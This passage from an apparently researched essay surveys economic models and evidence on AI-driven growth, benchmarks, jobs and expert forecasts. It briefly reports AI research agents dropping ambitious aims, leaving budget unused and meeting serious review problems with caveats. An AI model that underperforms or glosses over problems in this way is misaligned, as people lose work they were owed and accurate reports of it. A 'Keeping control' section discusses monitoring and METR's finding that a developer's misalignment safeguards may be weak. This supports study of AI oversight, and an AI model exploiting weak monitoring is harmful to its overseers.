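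Ord doubts that acceleration would go as far as some models imply. When the power of T is greater than 1, efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date, much as output does in Roodman's model of the world economy. Ord points out that each trip around the feedback loop takes time. If the first new generation of AI took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. But if no generation can take less than a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is.

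Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite at any date, for example if the rate of improvement is proportional to T × log T. Such growth would still be extremely fast, so his result corrects the models but offers little reassurance. He also notes that many of these models describe AI that does the same research more cheaply. They leave out any gains from AI becoming more intelligent, so real progress could be faster than they imply.

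### Weak links

AI researchers would also need computers to test their ideas on, data to train new systems on, and perhaps people with the judgement to choose promising projects. Whether a shortage of one input would hold up the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of machines falls by 10% relative to wages and the elasticity is 0.3, firms will use about 3% more machines relative to workers, so they will spend a smaller share of their money on machines. If the elasticity is 2, they will use about 20% more machines relative to workers and spend a larger share on them. Economists call inputs gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one.

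Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to the tasks that make up an economy. In a simple version of their model, total output, Y, depends on the output of each task as follows:

Y = (Y₁ᵖ + Y₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. The formula has the same form as the one Hanson used to join two growth modes, but it behaves differently when σ is below one, because the power p is then negative. When σ is 0.5, p is −1, and with two tasks the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). The table shows what happens when Y₂ stays at 1.

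| Output of the first task | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Infinite | 1 |

As the first task's output grows, 1/Y₁ shrinks toward zero, and total output cannot exceed that of the second task. Jones calls tasks that hold back the others "weak links". One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

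Another formula gives the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). In his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones uses software as an example. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so he says that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer. This result assumes that σ is 0.5. With the value of 0.3 that he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is under 1%.

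| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity between tasks matters a lot. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because one review of many studies found about that value for the elasticity between capital and labour, which in their model should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also note that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. We would expect this if computers and other inputs were complements, since the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

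That is good evidence about computers that could do only some tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that can learn to do the others. The calculation for cognitive labour also leaves out the gains from people moving to other jobs when AI takes over their work, and from some of the unlimited cognitive labour going into research. The 19% is best understood as the immediate effect, with the main effects coming later.

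The same reasoning applies to AI research itself. Suppose a company splits its research budget evenly between researchers and computing power for experiments, then gets unlimited AI researchers but no more computing power. If the elasticity is 0.5, its research can go at most twice as fast, and if it is 0.3, at most about 35% faster. Either limit would stop a software-only explosion early. Nobody knows the true elasticity, because AI companies' computing power has been growing while their algorithms have been improving. Researchers with unlimited time to think might also get much more out of each experiment.

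AI could also increase the supply of computing power, by designing better chips and earning the money to build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It puts the chance at 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for growth in chip production. These estimates are judgements, not model results. If they are right, a lack of computing power is more likely to delay acceleration than to prevent it, because factories and power stations take years to build.

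### How much past growth came from automation

Weak links could explain why major new technologies have not visibly changed the long-run rate of American growth. Average income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period in which people adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, points out that somebody told in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected far faster growth.

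Jones thinks the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. On that view, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave growth at 2%. The historical record is a good reason not to infer explosive growth from impressive technology alone. But no earlier invention could do nearly all the work that people do, so that record doesn't directly test how AGI would affect growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, people or machines can do any task, and a firm switches to machines once they are cheaper. The costs are equal at the moment of switching, so the firm gains only later, as machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that in American private business, machines have improved faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, ten years after the switch, a machine would do a task for about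 $70 for every $100 a worker would cost.

To make this estimate, Jones and Tonetti needed a record of which tasks machines had taken over and when. No such record exists, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. According to its answers, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with above-average labour costs first.

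They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in private-business productivity would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, and the cost of those tasks would have fallen almost to nothing. Lowering that cost further would hardly have raised productivity, because nearly all spending would have gone on the tasks that people did.

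This result is less secure than it sounds. With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%, while with an elasticity of 0.5 it is 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen. The bigger problem is the reliance on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks. If the true rate was half what it reported, the minimum difference between the annual improvement rates of machines and people drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in private business in that case, and with so small a difference their method could no longer show that automation mattered much. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much ChatGPT's answers vary, but the answers could be consistently wrong.

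### From 2% growth to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds itself up. Machines raise output, some of that output funds research, and the research produces better machines that can take over more tasks. They run the model once with machines improving at the rate they have in private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

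| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with a steady trend | 13% higher in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060 |

These figures come from the March 2026 version, which warns that the numbers may change. Jones's slides from May 2026 already show different figures, with slightly faster growth in the first case and 13% growth by 2040 in the second.

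The date of 2060 isn't a forecast, because growth in the fast case is already 4.2% when the simulation starts in 2020, roughly twice the actual rate, which makes the explosion come earlier. The simulation is useful for showing that weak links slow an explosion even when the feedback is very strong. A simple equation with the same feedback and starting growth rate reaches infinity in 23 years, while the full model takes about 40.

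The slow case is also less reassuring than its 2.5% growth rate suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. It is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. At 0.95, growth eventually rises to 19% a year, though this takes a very long time. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error in their measurements could mean that the slow case is actually explosive.

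Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Income still rises a lot on the way. Making 95% of tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by about 3.6 if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%.

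### Where the faster models differ

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, present a model in which change comes much faster. It has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better software could help people design better chips, which would help them write better software. Higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

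Jones and Tonetti's model can't produce this result because it has only one stock of ideas. An advance in AI software counts the same as an advance in farming, and neither has a special effect on further AI research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes this criticism of an earlier draft, and also objects that in their model new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion. In a real economy, a task that held back everything else would be extremely valuable to automate, and companies would direct their research at it.

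The point about directed research seems the stronger of the two. Whoever removes a weak link stands to make a large profit, and the model leaves out that incentive. But the incentive wouldn't remove weak links that depend on law or on customers' wishes, such as a rule that a doctor must sign a prescription. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, but that would change less than he implies, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do. The pace of change depends on how soon they become good enough at the last tasks.

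His remaining objection is that AI may change numbers that the model holds fixed. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow more slowly than it did in the past. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

Other economists start from an economy in which machines can do all work. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu explain why standard growth models then tend to predict explosive growth. An economy can't use its income to buy more people, but it can buy more AI workers, which produce income to buy still more. As in Roodman's model, new ideas then speed growth up further. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind and concluded that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research, while automating research alone might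 not.

The size of the increase depends on how productive the machines are. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and each $1 of capital produces $0.40 of output a year. A fully automated economy would then grow by 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3% a year, which is an ordinary rate. If the machines were twice as productive, it would grow by 11% a year, and if they were four times as productive, by 27%. Full automation makes such growth possible because a shortage of workers no longer limits how much better machines can add to output. Land, energy and raw materials could still limit it.

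Much of the dispute is therefore about when full automation will arrive. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view the elasticity hardly matters, because the remaining weak links would be constraints such as energy supplies rather than human labour.

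Bayesian Investor is right that the date of full automation matters more than the elasticity if that date is close. But the evidence for a date of 2030 is thin. It consists mainly of AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, some robotics research, and the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern, but some physical jobs, such as rewiring an old house, require a robot that can get behind the walls.

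Consistent with this, a survey of forecasters, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will improve. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 can still expect modest growth in 2045 if they think people will remain essential to building, caring and governing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has put its model *GATE* (2025) online so that users can change its assumptions about computing power, algorithms and automation. Because the results depend so much on assumptions, varying them is probably the best way to use any of these models.

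### Slow growth and pivotal change

Superintelligence could still be pivotal if Jones and Tonetti's slow case is right. GDP weights each product by what people spend on it, so something that becomes very cheap can transform the world while adding little to GDP. GDP also gives no extra weight to things that confer power. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during its 150 years of steady growth, and their arrival can't be identified from a graph of income per person.

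A decisive strategic advantage might require a lead in only a few fields, such as weapons design or hacking. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI may improve rapidly in a narrow range of abilities without becoming much better at most paid work. If that range included hacking, AI could greatly affect the balance of power while having little effect on output. In the paper with the same title as his slides, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because production requires every link to hold, while an attacker needs to break only one. He gives the example of somebody using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

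Taking and keeping control of a country, however, is more like production than sabotage, because many things have to go right. A regime that could automate its military planning but not its soldiers would still need the soldiers to obey. Slow progress in robotics would therefore be evidence against the kind of early lock-in MacAskill describes, in which machines enforce a constitution without human help. But a government could replace its police and soldiers long before anyone had automated nursing or plumbing, and growth figures would mostly reflect civilian jobs like these.

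A slow change can also be a very large one. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he doesn't think the final effect will be small just because it takes thirty years instead of five. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a burst of growth either. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines end up doing everything or people keep some tasks forever, so for most of this century someone watching only GDP couldn't tell which of those futures was coming.

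## What AI progress and use show so far

Besides GDP, researchers can observe which tasks AI systems complete, how much people use them, and whether firms that use them produce more. So far, AI systems' test scores have risen very fast, while economic statistics have hardly changed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like this.

### From a method to an effect

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but they think its transformative effects will take decades because a new capability has to go through several steps before it changes much. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build it into products, and people start to use them. Finally, organisations change how they work and governments change the law to take full advantage of it. In his slides, Narayanan matches each step with a kind of evidence: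 benchmarks for methods, trials with professionals for products, surveys for early use, and economic indicators for the reorganisation.

The later steps also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. Each improvement let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions, which produced the data for the next improvement. Developers could not safely rush this process.

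Another example is a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor's adoption figures are now old. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025 they added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months but only about 200 million a year later. Growth then picked up again, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor's more important point, that user counts reveal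 little about how people use a product, still holds. Nearly a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. They say that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people today have far more of it than their distant ancestors because of better knowledge and tools, not better brains. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and expect AI alone to be far ahead only where speed is decisive, as in chess. They think trained people are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

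*AI is not normal technology* objects that this is close to true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. But the comparison can still fail when the person adds nothing to the AI, as eventually happened in chess. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer, arguing that they could beat the best computers playing alone. By about 2013 the person no longer helped. The critique also points to predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Faster calculation doesn't obviously explain that jump.

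The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. In one set of experiments, the biggest request AI systems made was for people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience.

Their doubts matter less to the question of lock-in than one might expect, because Finnveden and colleagues assumed only human-level AI when they argued that institutions could last for millions of years. On the speed of change, Steve Newman similarly argues in *Lab vs. Life*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts, that millions of AI copies working at machine speed could have a large effect even if no AI ever had better insight than a person.

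### What the tests measure

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the easiest abilities to test are often the least useful. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. This objection applies less to several newer measures.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and scores them by the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, where a system must work out for itself what to do. People could solve all of the environments. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts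 how many of the top 100 have been resolved.

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) |
| Top 100 open problems resolved | at most 4 in any year | 32 in six months |

The freelance projects are the closest of these to ordinary paid work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, and Anthropic reports about 21% each for its earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But a freelance project begins after a client has decided what to buy and ends when the work is delivered, so it leaves out much of what employees do, such as finding out what customers need and dealing with problems that turn up months later.

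The score also doesn't show how dependable the system is. Narayanan explains in his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that an agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at 70% of tasks, in which case a firm could safely hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. His team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The models with the highest scores in the table came out after his talk.

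GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model and a product, since changing the software around the model raised its score by about 30 points. A low score may also be a poor guide to future performance, because eight months earlier no leading model had reached 1%.

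The most remarkable results are in mathematics, where people and AI resolved more of these problems in the past six months than mathematicians did from 1992 to 2025. Only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In July, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics.

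He can reasonably reply that anyone can check a proof. AI companies can train a system on millions of attempts at a task if a computer can mark each one right or wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks like these and open-ended ones.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to AI agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help and wrote papers, which those researchers rejected.

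In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the experiment, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. They mostly responded to serious problems found in automated reviews by adding caveats.

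This is useful evidence because an intelligence explosion requires AI to do research, including the parts that are hard to grade. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The experiment tested only one way of organising the agents, and a different setup might have done much better, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

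### What has changed at work

Software is the best place to look for early effects of AI, because programmers adopted it earlier than most people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

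A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law helps to explain the gap. If a share s of a job becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of software engineers' work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much coding, so k = 2.8. With s = 1/3, the formula gives 1.27, or 27% more output, close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because 180% is the top of their range and a third is a rough guess. But it shows that a large gain in coding is compatible with a modest gain in finished software.

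*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that was later undone did not rise. This is good evidence that AI does more than produce extra bad code. It is weaker evidence that the firm's products improved twice as fast, because developers might have split their work into smaller changes to meet the target.

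Science shows a similar pattern. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while only about 25% said that it had shrunk. AI seems to help scientists think of ideas faster than they can test them. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, since scientists with more ideas can choose better ones, but it does suggest that experiments will limit how much science speeds up.

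The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark. Both studies use data from before the models of 2026.

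National economic figures look ordinary. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was still below 5%, growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. A problem confined to people starting their careers could easily go unnoticed in these figures, because such workers are a small part of the labour force.

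Evidence from individual occupations is also easy to cherry-pick. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon outperform them. He also says that employment of translators has remained roughly stable, although his 2025 essay with Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

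### Keeping control

If the effects arrive slowly, people will have more time to decide how much to let AI do. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes control a manageable problem that needs neither a scientific breakthrough nor drastic laws. They would limit what AI systems can do instead of relying on the systems to have good goals. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what it needs, and install an automatic cutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

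They also expect markets to reward caution. Waymo, which has been careful, leads the self-driving car industry. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. For the dangers that remain, they prefer building resilience through better defences throughout society to restricting who may build or release advanced AI.

This picture has two important exceptions. The 2026 essay on government intervention accepts that misuse can spread faster than economic benefits, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI for an attack. The original essay leaves out military AI. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but Bostrom and others think somebody might use military power to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

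Newman summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's position as a prediction that there is no fast route to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to stay in charge even when it would be cheaper or more convenient not to. Benchmarks can help test the prediction, but they can't show what people will choose.

The best recent evidence on control comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals their developers didn't intend. METR (October 2026) examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training.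 It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This kind of reassurance gets weaker with each more capable model. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This suggests that the market hasn't yet produced adequate control, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because they rely on monitoring as an alternative to giving AI the right goals. It doesn't refute them, since METR reviewed only one developer and they can argue that companies should monitor better.

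The review also bears on lock-in. A ruler who wanted machines to enforce a constitution forever would have to know what goals the machines had, and a leading developer cannot yet demonstrate what goals even its own systems have. So probably nobody today could achieve a deliberate and dependable lock-in. The same ignorance makes it harder to rule out that a more capable system would pursue goals nobody had chosen.

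### Which predictions have held

Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction has held up well so far, since AI improved enormously in 2025 and 2026 without causing mass unemployment or a visible jump in economic growth. Some of their expectations about the technology have held up less well. In 2025 they wrote that programmers still had to hand-write much of the code that turns a model into a product, and they dismissed the idea that general methods were replacing this work. According to *AI is not normal technology*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code now writes about 90% of its own code.

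They have also become more interested in self-improving AI. In their 2025 essay, they discussed it briefly and thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a sudden breakthrough. Narayanan said in his 2026 talk that their framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thinks no achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, he and his colleagues made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first item on the research agenda of their new organisation, STABL.

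People who expected rapid AI progress have predicted the technology more accurately than its effects on society. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In 2021, before writing it, he published predictions for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and he has conceded this. Warnings of an imminent collapse in white-collar employment have also not come true so far.

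Both sides can explain AI's progress and use so far, so neither record shows who will be right about the next decade. Amdahl's law shows why both explanations fit. The table shows how much faster a whole job gets when AI speeds up part of it.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That part becomes 2.8 times as fast | That part becomes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
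| Two thirds | 1.75 times | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| All of it | 2.8 times | 100 times |

While AI does a third of the work, even a hundredfold improvement in it barely increases final output. The large gains come when it can do nearly everything. People who expect an explosion can therefore say that AI has not yet reached the last tasks, while those who expect slow change can say that it won't for decades. They disagree about how soon AI will be able to choose research questions, judge what customers want and take responsibility for results, and how soon people will let it.

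Future evidence could help decide between the two views. If software releases began to grow as fast as coding activity, steps other than coding would no longer be holding releases back. One of the main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion would also be gone if the original authors began to accept the papers AI agents wrote on their research questions.

### Why the data cannot show what will last

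Even perfect data on the present economy would be little help in predicting whether AI's later effects will be permanent. The studies of software and science cover at most a few years, and they measure how much people produce rather than whether people could undo the changes. Two changes could raise productivity by the same amount even if one were much harder to undo. For example, a firm that replaced half its programmers could hire programmers again, but a government that replaced its army with machines might find that nobody was left who could refuse its orders.

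The data also can't show whether events could easily have gone another way, which must be true for an effect to be pivotal. Economists can compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, but they can observe only one world history, and it doesn't yet include the arrival of superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but say they do not know what comes after it. They compare predicting that later period to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They could therefore be entirely right about the coming decades, and their evidence would still leave open whether superintelligence would be pivotal for the long-run future.

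Their expectation that people will stay in charge also depends on decisions nobody has made yet. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said that AI systems owning companies and hiring and firing people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems had good goals. He thinks people can prevent this, but it will take hard political work.

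## What surveys and forecasts say

Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict what will happen after the next few decades, but several research groups have asked experts, forecasters and the public to do so. The surveys cover when very capable AI will arrive, how much it will change the economy, and whether computers will ever be conscious.

### When AGI might arrive

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports answers from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI, as the report defines it, is well short of superintelligence. To qualify, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human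 labour.

The panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated the year, assuming this would happen. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, with a date of 2047.

Someone who gave all the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s, so 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The experts were also predicting a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, so that vote may never take place.

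### Growth if AI progress is fast

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked how likely each of several scenarios was to be the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario in which AI can finish coding tasks that would take a person five days.

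The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year. Karger and colleagues then asked respondents to assume the rapid scenario. The median economist predicted that in 2050 the economy would grow 3.5% a year, 55% of adults would be in the labour force, down from 62.6%, and the richest tenth would hold 80% of wealth. Experts from all fields combined predicted growth of around 4%.

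An extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, which matters but is a small effect for machines that can do almost everything. The economists' reasons included that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take time to build, and that populations are ageing. Some thought that war or social collapse might reduce growth.

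These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are weaker for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to build. The economists' 80% range for growth in that year is 1% to 7%, which leaves only about a 10% chance of faster growth. That looks overconfident, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth in such an economy, and nobody has seen one like it.

Disagreement about how capable AI will become explains only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

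### AI company staff and the public

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the American public and the staff of Anthropic, their employer, mostly the same questions. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online between 11 and 23 August 2026, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees the same month, all about 2030. These details come from a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026).

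Respondents estimated when AI would be technically able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for them. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, while 5% of American workers expected this of theirs.

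Staff use the most advanced models every day, so they may know something the public doesn't. People who expect little from AI are also less likely to join an AI company, and many staff have a financial interest in its success. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The public figure depends partly on how "don't know" answers are treated. Between 12% and 21% of the public gave that answer, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them lowers the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the 39% figure rose to 44%.

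Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. They conclude that the groups disagree more about AI's abilities than about how labour markets work. This seems to conflict with the economists' survey, but Sacher and colleagues compared a company's staff with the public, while the economists' survey covered disagreement among people who mostly study the subject for a living.

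### When computers might be conscious

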